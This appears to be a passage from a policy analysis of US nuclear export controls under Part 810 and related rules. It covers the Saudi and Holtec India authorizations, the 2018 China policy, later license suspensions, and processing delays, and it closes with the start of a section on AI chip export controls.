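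Members of Congress objected partly because they had not known about the approvals. Part 810 lets the department give a copy of an authorization to anyone who asks at its public reading room, about 30 days after the decision. But the applicant can prevent this by showing that disclosure would substantially harm its competitive position, and the companies that received the Saudi approvals had asked the department to withhold them. In June 2019, Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia revealed that officials had approved two of the seven authorizations after Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi, a journalist who lived in Virginia. One approval came 16 days after his death.

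Critics also worried that the approvals would weaken the American negotiating position. Earlier administrations had wanted Saudi Arabia to accept stronger inspections or give up enrichment and reprocessing before it got an agreement. If American companies were already helping, Saudi Arabia might have less reason to accept those terms.

This concern was reasonable but easy to exaggerate. Preliminary designs could help Saudi Arabia choose a supplier but could not give it an American reactor, so Washington kept most of its leverage. The complaint about secrecy seems stronger. Congress couldn't judge how much know-how the companies were sharing if it didn't know the authorizations existed, and the government could probably protect a bid without hiding the whole decision from lawmakers.

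Congress mainly responded by trying to control the later stages. Lawfare's *Civil Nuclear Cooperation Through 123 Agreements* describes proposals that would have required Congress to approve an agreement before it took effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* reports that through fiscal year 2025 Congress restricted the use of certain funds to support nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia unless the country accepted the stronger conditions.

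### The Saudi agreement of 2026

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 123 agreement and a bilateral safeguards agreement on July 22, 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The 123 agreement would last 30 years. The Straits Times' *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* reports that it calls for building Westinghouse AP1000 reactors.

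The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to give up enrichment or reprocessing, as the United Arab Emirates did in 2009. It also does not require an Additional Protocol. The two countries would study whether to build an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia. A further study could lead to enrichment of up to 20 percent, according to KJLH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*.

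The ceiling in Part 810 is also 20 percent, but uranium at 20 percent is much closer to weapons grade than it sounds, because most of the unwanted uranium-238 is already gone. One kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in about 140 kilograms of natural uranium, 5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, or about 1.1 kilograms enriched to 90 percent.

As a senator, Marco Rubio led legislation with Ed Markey of Massachusetts to prevent Saudi enrichment. As secretary of state, he defended the agreement by arguing that Saudi Arabia could otherwise have turned to China or Russia. His argument resembles the Part 810 factor about help from other suppliers. It is a good reason to sell the kingdom power reactors, but a weaker reason to help it enrich uranium. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that Saudi Arabia would seek a nuclear weapon if Iran got one, and the administration itself described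 some of his public statements as "concerning."

The administration also classified two side letters to the Saudi deal. JNS's *House Dems introduce resolution to disapprove Saudi nuclear deal* reports that 18 senators, including two Republicans, asked for their release. The Arms Control Association (2026) thinks the letters probably contain further terms for cooperation on enrichment. If so, Congress has more reason to want them public than it had with the earlier authorizations, which allowed only preliminary work.

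President Trump sent the Saudi nuclear agreement to Congress on August 24. The 90-day review period began on September 14 and was due to end on December 13, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). To stop the agreement, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution in that time and override a likely veto. Congress has never passed a resolution against a civil nuclear agreement.

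Markey and Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon introduced such a resolution on October 15. In early December, ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) reported that congressional aides expected a close vote within days. Merkley said the House could not vote before the deadline, so the resolution had little chance of stopping the agreement.

Even after the review ends, the agreement cannot enter into force until the governments exchange diplomatic letters. Trump has also said the agreement depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Muslim states have normalized relations with Israel. As of early December 2026, the agreement was signed but not in force.

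Even if the agreement takes effect, American engineers may still need specific authorizations, because an agreement does not automatically put a country on Part 810's list.

Enrichment technology would need separate approval unless the agreement, or a later arrangement under it, specifically authorized the transfer. Under Part 810, the Secretary would have to consider the missing Additional Protocol, but could still approve the transfer if it met Sections 127 and 128 and the other requirements. Part 810 gives Congress no vote on that decision, which helps explain the demand reported in Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). Senators Merkley and Markey want a written commitment that the administration will not transfer enrichment technology after the initial two-year study without another congressional review and vote. The administration had not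 agreed to this.

### Holtec's authorization for India

India, by contrast, had a 123 agreement from 2008 but remained off Part 810's country list when the department rewrote the rules in 2015, so an American company needed specific authorization to share even ordinary reactor technology there. India has never joined the NPT and keeps some of its nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards.

On March 26, 2025, the department granted one to Holtec International, an American company developing a small reactor called the SMR-300. This allowed Holtec to share unclassified technology for the reactor with three companies in India: its subsidiary Holtec Asia, Tata Consulting Engineers, and Larsen & Toubro, a large engineering firm.

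Under the authorization, the three companies could not pass the technology to anyone else in India, or to any country other than the United States, without written US consent. They could use it only for peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, and not for weapons or any other military purpose.

The Nuclear Power Corporation of India, the state company that runs the country's power reactors, was not one of the three approved recipients. Holtec could develop the project with its private partners but would need further permission before giving controlled designs to the state company.

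Naming the recipients gives the government some control over know-how that it cannot recover. Officials know which companies have the technology, and those companies know that they need consent to share it. This is especially useful in India, where some facilities are under safeguards and others are not. But this control depends on Holtec and its partners keeping track of their drawings and employees, because IAEA inspectors count nuclear material and do not monitor where engineers work.

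## What did the 2018 policy change for nuclear exports to China?

China also has a 123 agreement, which the United States renewed in 2015. On October 11, 2018, the Trump administration announced that it would normally refuse many of the exports this agreement allows. It was able to do this without ending the agreement or having Congress change the Atomic Energy Act, because a 123 agreement permits nuclear trade but does not guarantee it, and officials already had to judge whether each export would harm the United States. With the new policy, the administration told companies in advance how officials would make that judgment for China.

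### Which exports did the policy restrict?

The Department of Energy's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* sets a "presumption of approval" for some exports and a "presumption of denial" for others, but neither presumption is final. The Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China* (2018) quotes an email in which the department explained that it could override a presumption of denial if the United States could enforce measures that sufficiently reduced the proliferation risk. Officials could also refuse an export with a presumption of approval if they found the risk too great.

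Much of the policy depends on the reactor design. The AP1000 is a large Westinghouse reactor that China has built under a 2007 technology transfer agreement. The CAP1000 is the Chinese version, and the CAP1400 is a larger Chinese design based on it. The Hualong One is a Chinese reactor that competes with American ones. The policy also covers small modular reactors, which manufacturers plan to build largely in factories, and "advanced" reactors, which here means those not cooled by ordinary water.

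| | Technology (Part 810) | Equipment and components (Part 110) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing projects | Presumption of approval for extending or amending authorizations, if the technology moved before January 1, 2018 (small and advanced reactors excepted) | Presumption of approval for AP1000s, CAP1000s and identical major components for CAP1400s |
| Small and advanced reactors | Presumption of denial | Presumption of approval, if the buyer learns only how to install and operate them |
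| Chinese competitors | No separate rule | Presumption of denial for the Hualong One and for unique US components for the CAP1400 |
| Other new technology | Presumption of denial after January 1, 2018, except for operational safety or to support the sale of a commercially available item | Not applicable |
| Source code; certain engineering and manufacturing techniques | No approval | Not applicable |
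| China General Nuclear | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

China General Nuclear (CGN) is a state-owned company that builds and runs nuclear power plants. The policy also covers its subsidiaries and related entities. Exports of nuclear material, such as fuel, have a presumption of approval unless they are going to CGN.

The policy calls for case-by-case review of exports to all other Chinese buyers. Officials weigh the economic and strategic benefits of the export against the risk of military diversion, the risk to US national and economic security, and any risk from the companies involved. They can attach conditions to an approval. Even where a presumption applies, officials still have to examine the particular sale.

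Only source code and the unnamed techniques are refused outright. Morgan Lewis (2018), a law firm, said that refusing source code was already the practice. The January 1 cutoff came nine months before the announcement. The firm read it as applying to requests that companies *filed* after that date, but the policy refers to *transfers* after it.

For small and advanced reactors, the policy presumes approval for hardware exports but generally presumes denial for transfers of know-how. A Chinese utility might be able to buy an American small reactor and learn to run it, but it could not expect to receive the design. This resembles the "black box" condition for enrichment plants, and it would be hard to apply. The seller would need an NRC license for the reactor and the Energy Department's permission to train the operators. The exception for commercially available items might cover the training,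 but it is unclear whether a new type of reactor would qualify. China's safety regulators would probably also want design information beyond what is needed for installation and operation.

### Why did the government act?

The National Security Council began reviewing nuclear trade with China in 2017. A US official told reporters that the reason was China's "accelerated efforts" to acquire American intellectual property and technology, including by illicit means. The official said China wanted to help its military programs and gain an advantage over American businesses.

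Officials' military concern, according to the Congressional Research Service, was that China could use small reactor technology to improve its submarines and other naval vessels, floating power plants in the South China Sea, or reactors on disputed islands there. A 2015 US assessment had also warned that China might adapt the AP1000's unusual sealed coolant pumps for naval reactors.

So the government already knew about the main danger when it renewed the agreement. The Energy Department explained that it had since learned more. A defense law passed in November 2015 gave the Director of National Intelligence a formal role in reviewing Part 810 requests, and an official said the extra resources had produced information that increased the department's concerns. Outsiders can't easily judge this explanation because the government did not publish the intelligence.

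The example of illicit acquisition that the government could discuss publicly was a criminal case. In 2016 prosecutors charged CGN, along with a naturalized American citizen born in Taiwan and his company. The man pleaded guilty in January 2017. According to the indictment, the aim was to help CGN design and make reactor components faster and with lower research costs.

The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Measures to Prevent China's Illegal Diversion* (2018) said CGN was under indictment for "conspiring to steal U.S. nuclear technology." But the Congressional Research Service quotes the charge as conspiring to take part in producing special nuclear material in China without authorization. That is the offense in Section 57b, which a person can commit by giving expert advice without stealing anything. If the charge was true, the case showed that CGN was willing to get American help outside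 the licensing system, but not that it had diverted anything to the military.

Unusually, the presumption of denial for CGN lasts until the US government is satisfied with how the company deals with the indictment, so it seems partly meant to make a foreign state-owned company answer the charges in a US court.

### How did one policy work through two agencies?

The policy most directly affected the Secretary of Energy's decisions under Part 810. Nearly 30 requests involving China were already on hold because of worries about diversion and proliferation, and the policy gave officials rules for deciding them. Officials expected the "vast majority" of existing authorizations to continue unchanged.

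Congress gets more information about these decisions than it did about the Saudi authorizations. Under the 2015 defense law, the Secretary must notify several committees at least 14 days before authorizing a transfer to China or Russia and tell them whether any agency the Secretary must consult objected. Congress also receives a description of the authorizations at least every 90 days and an annual assessment of whether the recipient country is complying with their terms.

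Under Part 110, the presumptions are only the executive branch's recommendations to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to the agency's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China*, which it still listed in October 2025. The NRC cannot issue a license without a favorable recommendation, so a presumption of denial makes refusal almost certain, but the NRC can still refuse a license that has a presumption of approval.

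Applications from Curtiss-Wright, the American company that supplies the AP1000's coolant pumps, show how the policy works for an existing project. In December 2021 the company asked to add a third reactor at the Sanmen plant to its license for minor components. The NRC asked the State Department for its views before acting on the application. In April 2022 Curtiss-Wright applied to amend a separate license for pump parts for the Sanmen and Haiyang plants. *Issuance of License Without Waiting for Expiration of 30 Days Public Notice* (Habighorst) records that the NRC did not wait for the usual comment period to end. In February 2025 the company applied to export four more pumps and two replacements for Sanmen's fourth reactor (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Curtiss-Wright Corporation; Export License Application*, 2025).

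These were pumps for the AP1000 and its Chinese version, the kind that had raised concern in the 2015 assessment. The government may have reasoned that China already had such pumps to study, so refusing to export more would eliminate American jobs without protecting much. That is plausible, but the policy did not address one of the most specific military risks the government had identified.

The presumption against exporting components for the Hualong One also raises a legal question. Officials can consider competitiveness under Part 810, but the NRC's test is the "common defense and security," and a Chinese reactor does not obviously threaten that by competing with Westinghouse. The government could argue that national security requires a healthy nuclear industry, but that argument would let officials call almost any help to a foreign competitor a security risk.

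### What did the NRC and Commerce add later?

The 2018 policy applied to exports that needed an individual decision, so CGN could still receive small amounts of some materials under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) general licenses. The NRC suspended this authority in September 2021, on the executive branch's recommendation. Its *Order Suspending General License Authority To Export Radioactive Material and Deuterium* (2021) describes the change as an extension of the 2018 policy. Deuterium is a form of hydrogen used in both reactors and nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Suspends Nuclear Trade With Chinese Group* (2021) linked the order to concern about China's growing nuclear arsenal. By then CGN was also on Commerce's Entity List, which restricts exports to particular foreign organizations.

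In August 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) went further and suspended the general licenses for exporting special nuclear material, source material and deuterium for nuclear use to anywhere in China. According to the NRC's *Order Suspending General License Authority to Export Special Nuclear Material* (2023), the executive branch wanted better "oversight and control." Companies could still export these materials, but they now had to apply for a specific license. The change affected small shipments, because fuel for a power reactor had always needed a specific license. Steptoe points out that China had also never qualified for the general license for minor reactor components.

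At the same time, Commerce tightened its own rules by requiring licenses for China and Macau for items including generators and other equipment for nuclear plants, as well as depleted uranium, graphite and deuterium for non-nuclear uses. Export Compliance Daily's *US Tightens China-Related Nuclear Export Controls* (2023) notes that some applications could face extended review or denial. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the new controls also covered turbines and containers for nuclear material. Neither the NRC's license nor the 2018 presumptions for reactor equipment would have covered steam turbines.

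### The license suspensions of 2025

In 2018 the government left existing NRC licenses in effect. During the 2025 trade war, however, the Commerce Department suspended licenses that companies already held for parts and equipment for Chinese nuclear power plants, according to four people cited that June in Reuters' *US suspends licenses to ship nuclear plant parts to China*.

The suspensions affected business worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to two sources in a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder. Commerce licenses typically last four years, so a suspension could have interrupted years of planned deliveries. China was restricting exports of critical metals at the time, but Reuters could not establish whether the suspensions were part of the trade dispute. If they were, officials were using nuclear licenses to bargain, which has little to do with whether a particular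 valve or gauge could help a submarine.

In July 2025 Commerce let GE Aerospace resume shipping jet engines to China. *GE Allowed to Resume Jet Engine Shipments to China*, another Reuters report, said that at least one other aerospace company had also regained its licenses. It mentioned the nuclear suspensions but did not say that Commerce had lifted them. As of December 2026, there was no clear public account of whether the nuclear licenses were active again, had expired or remained suspended.

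### Were the restrictions too late?

The 2018 restrictions probably came too late for large reactors. The AP1000 technology agreement was already 11 years old, and the U.S. government could not take back what Chinese engineers had learned. By June 2026 China was building a version of the AP1000 "at industrial scale," according to *U.S. Bets Billions of Dollars in Low-Cost Loans Can Revive Nuclear Power* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Westinghouse. The article also reported that the Energy Department would offer $17.5 billion in loans to help American utilities order the original.

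China also had less need for foreign parts by then, and Hualong One reactors were already operating. The American Nuclear Society's *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China* (2025) cites an analyst affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences who thought American limits on chips and chipmaking machines had "real teeth" but the nuclear limits did not. A Chinese analyst has an obvious reason to play down American pressure, but China's construction program supports his view on large reactors.

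The effect on American sales is harder to measure. In a 2018 statement quoted by Daily Energy Insider, the Nuclear Energy Institute called the commercial impact "clearly significant" because the policy would shut various technologies out of the world's largest market. The institute gave no figure and was still assessing the impact. Already approved transfers for the AP1000 seemed largely safe. World Nuclear News' *NEI to review US-China export policy* (2018) reported that Dan Lipman, a senior official at the institute, asked for careful implementation to limit the harm.

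The best available figure, hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, covers business that the Commerce suspensions put at risk, which may not equal lost sales. It also doesn't measure the effect of the 2018 policy. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Imran Khalid, 2026) describes a survey in which 82 percent of American companies facing long delays for China licenses said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The survey covered many industries, though, and its sponsor, the U.S.-China Business Council, represents companies that want to sell to China. Some nuclear sales would have disappeared anyway as China replaced imports with its own parts.

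The government can fairly reply that it never set out to stop China from building power plants. Energy Secretary Rick Perry was concerned about China's effort to obtain technology outside the agreed channels, and his department said it was weighing long-term security against the immediate cost to industry. The government has published no evidence that the policy protected naval technology, though China's success with civil reactors does not show that it failed to do so.

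The case for the 2018 policy is stronger for small and advanced reactors than for the Hualong One. American companies were still developing many of the newer designs in 2018, so officials could block their transfer before the most useful details had left the country. China had its own program, and put a gas-cooled advanced reactor into commercial operation in December 2023, but American designs and source code could still have saved its engineers time. Refusing to export an ordinary component for a Hualong One protects much less. If a Chinese manufacturer can make the part, it gains a customer and a reason to improve.

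## Why have Part 810 authorizations been slow, and have reforms helped?

Nearly 30 requests involving China were on hold when the Trump administration announced its 2018 policy, but companies had complained about delays under Part 810 for years before that. A specific authorization has often taken most of a year, and sometimes much longer. Foreign governments can be slow to give the assurances that the State Department wants, and the Energy Department's own reviews have been slow too. The average wait for an approved application fell from 14 months in fiscal year 2017 to eight in 2018, apparently because officials began doing several reviews at the same time. It then rose to nine months and was still nine in 2020. (Federal fiscal years end on September 30.)

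### Where do applications wait?

The most detailed breakdown is in GAO's *Nuclear Commerce* (2014), which covers all 89 specific authorizations that the Secretary of Energy granted from 2008 through 2013. GAO divided the process into three stages:

- Initial review: the National Nuclear Security Administration analyzes the application, with help from experts at the national laboratories, the department's Office of Nuclear Energy and its lawyers.
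- Interagency review: Commerce, Defense and the NRC give their views. The State Department must concur, and normally gets written assurances from the foreign government first.
- Final review: the lawyers and the Office of Nuclear Energy examine the application again, and staff prepare a recommendation for the Secretary.

| Stage | Target | Median, all applications | Median, deemed exports | Median, other exports |
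|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial review | 30 days | 71 days | 122 days | 66 days |
| Interagency review | 30 days | 105 days | About 50 days | About 125 days |
| Final review | None for the whole stage | 125 days | 285 days | About 114 days |

The median times at each stage for all applications add up to about 300 days, a rough guide to the total wait because few applications would take exactly the median time at every stage. The department missed its target for the initial review in 80 of the 89 cases and its target for the interagency review in 85.

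In the final stage, staff were supposed to send the Secretary a recommendation within 30 days of hearing from the other agencies, or within 60 days if the agencies disagreed. The department did not track when staff sent these recommendations. GAO could determine the date for only ten applications, and nine of those missed the 30-day target.

Some of the variation in review times makes sense. Officials took 29 days for the initial review of a plan to advise the nuclear regulator of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), because they had just examined a nearly identical application. They spent 186 days on an application to send more sensitive technology, for making mixed oxide fuel, to the United Kingdom.

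### Are foreign assurances the main problem?

In its annual reports to Congress for fiscal years 2017 to 2020, the Energy Department said the most significant delays came from waiting for foreign governments to give written assurances. In an earlier case of this kind, officials asked other agencies in April 2009 for their views on sending a computer program to a Chinese university for teaching and research. The State Department concurred in January 2011, about two weeks after the Chinese government gave its assurance.

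But GAO's figures for deemed exports suggest that assurances were only part of the problem. For a deemed export, the foreign employee signs the assurance, so there is no need to wait for a foreign government to provide one. These applications got through the interagency stage much faster than applications for other exports, but they were slower in both of the stages the Energy Department handles. The median times for the three stages add up to more than 450 days for deemed exports, compared with about 300 for other exports.

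One application, to give Indian nationals access to technology at an American nuclear facility, spent 241 days in final review. The department's lawyers had concerns about the application package, as they did with nine other applications. After the lawyers finished their revisions and staff recommended approval, the Secretary approved it within two weeks.

In another case, the Defense Department wanted to restrict what some foreign employees could see. Officials put the application on hold for ten months while the department reconsidered. It dropped the restrictions after looking at the employees' backgrounds and the Energy Department's analysis. The Defense Department was right to check, but ten months seems long for a question about particular people whose employer could presumably supply their records.

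Other waits had little to do with procedure. In January 2008, a company applied to send nuclear fuel specifications to Russia. The application had reached the final stage when Russia went to war with Georgia that August, and the United States then suspended civil nuclear cooperation. When cooperation resumed in 2010, officials had to consult the other agencies again. The application took more than two years, but much of the delay came from a foreign policy decision, as with the later hold on Chinese applications. A more efficient office would not and should not have made that decision any sooner.

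### What did the Energy Department change?

In 2013, while it was rewriting Part 810, the department began work on a Process Improvement Plan. An outside team used Six Sigma, a management method for finding the causes of errors and delays. The team analyzed data from 1982 to 2015 and interviewed several dozen people who knew the process. Its recommendations ranged from better data management to more help for exporters. In December 2015, after GAO's review, the department also set targets for every stage, including the final one, according to GAO's follow-up on its recommendations.

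The 2015 rule made some applications unnecessary. Its general authorization for foreign nationals at NRC-licensed plants covered some deemed exports of the kind GAO had found slow to be approved. But the Secretary still approved about 18 applications for specific authorizations a year from fiscal 2017 through 2020, compared with about 15 a year in the period GAO reviewed.

The Department of Energy's *Amendment to Procedures Established Pursuant to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* (2016) gives staff ten days to check that an application is complete and that Part 810 covers the activity. It also adds the intelligence review that Congress had required for China and Russia.

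The department also built e810, an online system that companies can use to apply for specific authorization, file reports and ask whether Part 810 covers an activity. They previously did all of this on paper. Officials told GAO in 2014 that the planned system would let exporters follow an application through each stage, including the interagency review. This could help a company plan its bid even if the decision took just as long.

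The biggest changes to the reviews themselves came in fiscal 2018. Officials had done some reviews one after another, but now most could go ahead while the State Department waited for the foreign government's assurances. The department also removed duplicate reviews and gave its own offices deadlines.

Delegating the final decision was another possible way to speed up authorizations, but the department made less use of it. In 2014, GAO noted that the law did not let the Secretary delegate that decision. Congress later required the department's annual reports to name any officer to whom the Secretary had delegated a decision, which suggests that delegation had become possible. The Secretary delegated none in fiscal 2019 or 2020.

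### Did the waits get shorter?

The Department of Energy's *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2018) and its 2019, 2020 and 2021 editions give the results for four fiscal years:

| Fiscal year | Applications closed | Approved | Denied | Withdrawn by the company | Returned without action | Average time for approved applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 38 | 18 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 14 months |
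| 2018 | 32 | 16 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 8 months |
| 2019 | 48 | 24 | 4 | 15 | 5 | 9 months |
| 2020 | 30 | 15 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 9 months |

The department also reduced its backlog, closing 148 applications over the four years while receiving 121.

The Department of Energy says it cut processing times for approved applications by nearly half between 2016 and 2020. That seems a real improvement, but there are several reasons to treat the figure with caution.

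The department starts counting processing time only when the applicant has supplied all the information it needs. It also introduced a "docketing" step, in which staff and the company settle missing details and questions of scope before the application moves forward. This step is sensible, but a company that spends three months answering questions and then nine months waiting for a decision has waited a year, while the department counts only nine months. GAO counted from the date of submission, so its figures are not directly comparable with the department's.

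The averages also leave out applications that the Secretary never approved. Officials can return an application without action if a foreign government does not provide its assurances in good time. They returned 15 applications this way in fiscal 2017, nearly as many as the Secretary approved. If one of those applications had instead been approved after a two-year wait for assurances, it would have raised the average.

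With so few approvals, a few old cases can also change the average. The 2019 average included three Chinese applications that had been on hold before the October 2018 policy. Without them, it would have been six months, which implies that the three took very roughly 30 months each.

Finally, the department was comparing itself with a bad period. A Nuclear Innovation Alliance study, described in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *New Study Calls for Reforms to Speed Up Nuclear Exports*, found that specific authorizations took an average of 130 days in the 1990s and almost 400 days by the time of the study. If the department and the study measured processing times in similar ways, the reforms undid only part of the earlier slowdown.

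The timing suggests that e810 was not the main reason for the improvement. The department had the system running before fiscal 2018, but the average for 2017 was still 14 months. The drop coincided with the parallel reviews and internal deadlines. The department emphasized these changes and the removal of duplicate reviews, while acknowledging "other factors." Its annual reports don't break down the average by stage, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

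Progress then stopped in fiscal 2020, when the pandemic delayed the intelligence reviews that staff needed to finish work on Chinese and Russian applications. Figures for later years are hard to find, even though the law requires an annual report.

### Did faster reviews mean easier approval?

The Secretary approved 47 percent of the applications closed in fiscal 2017 and exactly half in each of the next three years. This share should have risen if officials had saved time by approving applications with less scrutiny.

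Denials became more common, rising from none in GAO's six-year period and in fiscal 2017 and 2018 to four each in fiscal 2019 and 2020. The China policy, with its presumptions of denial, took effect less than two weeks into fiscal 2019 and probably explains part of the increase, but the annual reports do not name the countries involved.

The low number of denials can be misleading because a company that expects a refusal may withdraw its application first. Withdrawals rose from 13 percent of closed applications in 2017 to 33 percent in 2020. But some companies may have withdrawn because they lost a contract or no longer needed the authorization.

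The annual reports do not describe the conditions attached to authorizations, so there is less evidence on them. In 2010 the State Department and the UAE agreed on standard assurances that limited the technology to civil nuclear power and prohibited retransfer without US consent. Holtec's 2025 authorization for India contained the same basic limits and named the companies that could receive the technology. This recent case gives no sign that officials have dropped the main conditions to save time, though one case can't show that they have kept every condition.

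### Are other suppliers faster?

*Nuclear Export Controls* (Glasgow, Teplinsky and Markus, 2012) is the most detailed comparison of the American, Russian, Japanese, South Korean and French systems. The American industry paid for the study, which lawyers at the firm Pillsbury prepared for the Nuclear Energy Institute. It is now old, and describes the law as of June 2011.

The study put the time for a specific authorization at six months to well over a year. The NRC usually needed a year or more to license a country's first reactor, major components or fuel, and about nine months for later exports, so approval for hardware was not necessarily quicker than approval for know-how. Most of the other countries had a single licensing agency. A Japanese exporter dealt with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, while an American one might have to deal with the NRC and the Energy, State and Commerce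 Departments.

The lawyers compared actual American review times with the time limits in Russian, Japanese and South Korean law, and concluded that the American reviews took significantly longer. A fair comparison would need the foreign agencies' actual times, because agencies can miss their deadlines. The Energy Department had 30-day targets, and GAO found that it nearly always missed them. Foreign agencies may have kept to their limits more often.

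The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Export Control Reform*, an undated web page, claims that other leading suppliers take five weeks to three months for equivalent authorizations, compared with "several months" in the United States. Such a gap is plausible because the other systems involve fewer agencies. But the institute represents the companies that want faster approvals, so its figures are weaker evidence than an independent audit would be.

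The Pillsbury study is more useful for comparing the rules. In 2011 the Energy Department controlled technical information related to a reactor coolant pump, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines covered only information for developing, producing or using one. The 2015 rule adopted the narrower wording. The study also found that Japan, South Korea and France had many of the same retransfer consent rights as the United States, and that Russia and Japan also controlled deemed exports. The American system was therefore more unusual for the number of offices that had to agree than for its requirements.

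### Who loses when approval takes a year?

According to GAO, a Part 810 application is typically an American company's first step into a wider nuclear relationship with a foreign customer. A delay at this stage can therefore cost the company much more than the value of the first design package. One exporter told GAO that Chinese clients had advised it not to bid if it would need a specific authorization. An Indian engineer at an American nuclear plant needed an authorization to do the full job, but it took 14 months and the engineer left before it arrived. Universities said the rules made it harder to recruit foreign students and faculty.

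Companies also complained that they could not predict the wait. Interagency reviews for the UAE alone took from 27 to 344 days. A company can plan for a nine-month wait if it knows about it when preparing its bid, but it will find it much harder to make promises to a customer if the answer might come in six months or in two years.

The argument about rival suppliers is that a customer tired of waiting can buy elsewhere, and the United States then loses both the sale and its influence over how the customer uses the technology. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2017) pointed out that the UAE could have obtained reactor technology from several other countries if the United States had declined to do business with it. When the Department of Energy updated Part 810 in 2015, it also noted the rise of vendors from France, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Canada.

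These problems are real, but it is hard to say how many sales the United States lost because of Part 810. Most of the evidence comes from companies with an interest in looser rules. GAO also noted that some foreign competitors are state-owned or receive subsidies and strong political support. An American company that gets its authorization in three months could still lose to a state-owned competitor that offers the buyer a cheap loan.

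### What is the delay for?

The best argument for waiting for the assurances is that they are an important part of the control. The buyer's government has a strong reason to give them while its utility is waiting for the designs, but much less once the designs have arrived.

The government's checks after a transfer have also been limited. In 2014 officials told GAO that they analyzed fewer than 10 percent of companies' reports in depth. GAO recommended choosing those reports by risk, but the department chose not to adopt such a procedure. In fiscal 2020 it reviewed 628 reports for compliance but did not say how closely. If officials are unlikely to discover a problem later, they have more reason to be careful before approving a transfer.

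None of this justifies leaving an application waiting for legal review. Officials can save time without asking for less, as they did with the standard assurances for the UAE. The two governments agreed on the wording once, so they did not have to renegotiate it for each of the many applications involving the country. This works best when both governments expect to deal with each other often. The Energy Department has also written a guide for embassy staff on how to obtain assurances, which could help in countries where few officials have handled such a request.

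Governments can also approve a group of transfers in advance. In fiscal 2017, some American work with China did not need the Secretary's approval under Part 810 because a subsequent arrangement to the 123 agreement specifically authorized certain technology transfers. Advance approval saves time, but officials must decide before they know how the relationship will develop. The US government introduced much stricter rules for China the next year.

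### What have the 2025 order and law achieved?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), on May 23, 2025. It begins with the need for reliable power at critical defense facilities, but Section 8 promotes nuclear exports. The order requires the State Department to seek at least 20 additional 123 agreements by January 3, 2029, and to renegotiate those that will soon expire.

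Congress gave similar instructions in the International Nuclear Energy Act, which became law on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defense authorization act. As Morgan Lewis' *National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2026 Creates Holistic Strategy* explains, the act also:

- creates a Nuclear Export Working Group of senior officials to write a ten-year trade strategy with export targets;
- authorizes $15.5 million a year through 2030 for work with allies on advanced reactors, and up to the same amount for helping countries that are new to nuclear power; and
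- required a separate strategy, due in June 2026, for competing with Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom.

The new programs could help American companies find customers, and countries with better-trained regulators might answer requests for assurances sooner. But none of the provisions that Morgan Lewis describes sets a deadline for Part 810 decisions or changes the test the Secretary must apply.

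A new 123 agreement would not automatically speed up an application either. Morgan Lewis says the Energy Department treats an agreement as a minimum requirement for general authorization. Exporters would save the most time if the department then added the country to its list of generally authorized destinations, as it did with Thailand in 2026.

The Department of Energy (2026) described its progress under Section 8 that June. The department mentioned Thailand, its own support for negotiations on several new agreements, and more automation in e810, but gave no processing times, so there is no good public evidence yet that either the order or the act has made specific authorizations faster.

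The number of applications may also grow. Ted Jones of the Nuclear Energy Institute told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 28 No. 33* that more than 30 countries were developing nuclear power for the first time, most of them without a 123 agreement, and that this would put "a lot of pressure" on the process. Automation can help with forms and tracking, but not with getting an inexperienced foreign ministry to answer a request for assurances.

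Officials are also under political pressure to approve exports. The National Nuclear Security Administration's nonproliferation office is meant to stop nuclear threats, but the summer issue of its newsletter, *DNN Sentinel* (2026), was about how the office advances "energy dominance" and carries out the President's nuclear orders. The two aims can be compatible, especially for ordinary reactor technology. They are more likely to conflict over enrichment, where Senators Merkley and Markey want an extra vote on Saudi Arabia that would add a step to the process.

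## How does US export law treat AI chips, remote access and expertise today?

The Commerce Department controls AI exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which also cover reactor simulators and bulk zirconium. As of December 2026, companies generally need a license to send the most powerful AI chips to about 45 countries. They also need one for foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Most advice on how to train an AI model needs no license. In June 2026 Commerce barred all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, but lifted the order 18 days later.

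### One list for goods, software and technology

Nuclear law divides equipment and know-how between two agencies. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles both, using a single list. Each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter gives the type of item:

| Letter | What it covers | Example |
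|---|---|---|
| A | Equipment and components | 3A090, advanced chips; 4A090, computers that contain them |
| B | Production and testing equipment | 3B001, chipmaking machines |
| C | Materials | 3C002, light-sensitive coatings for making chips |
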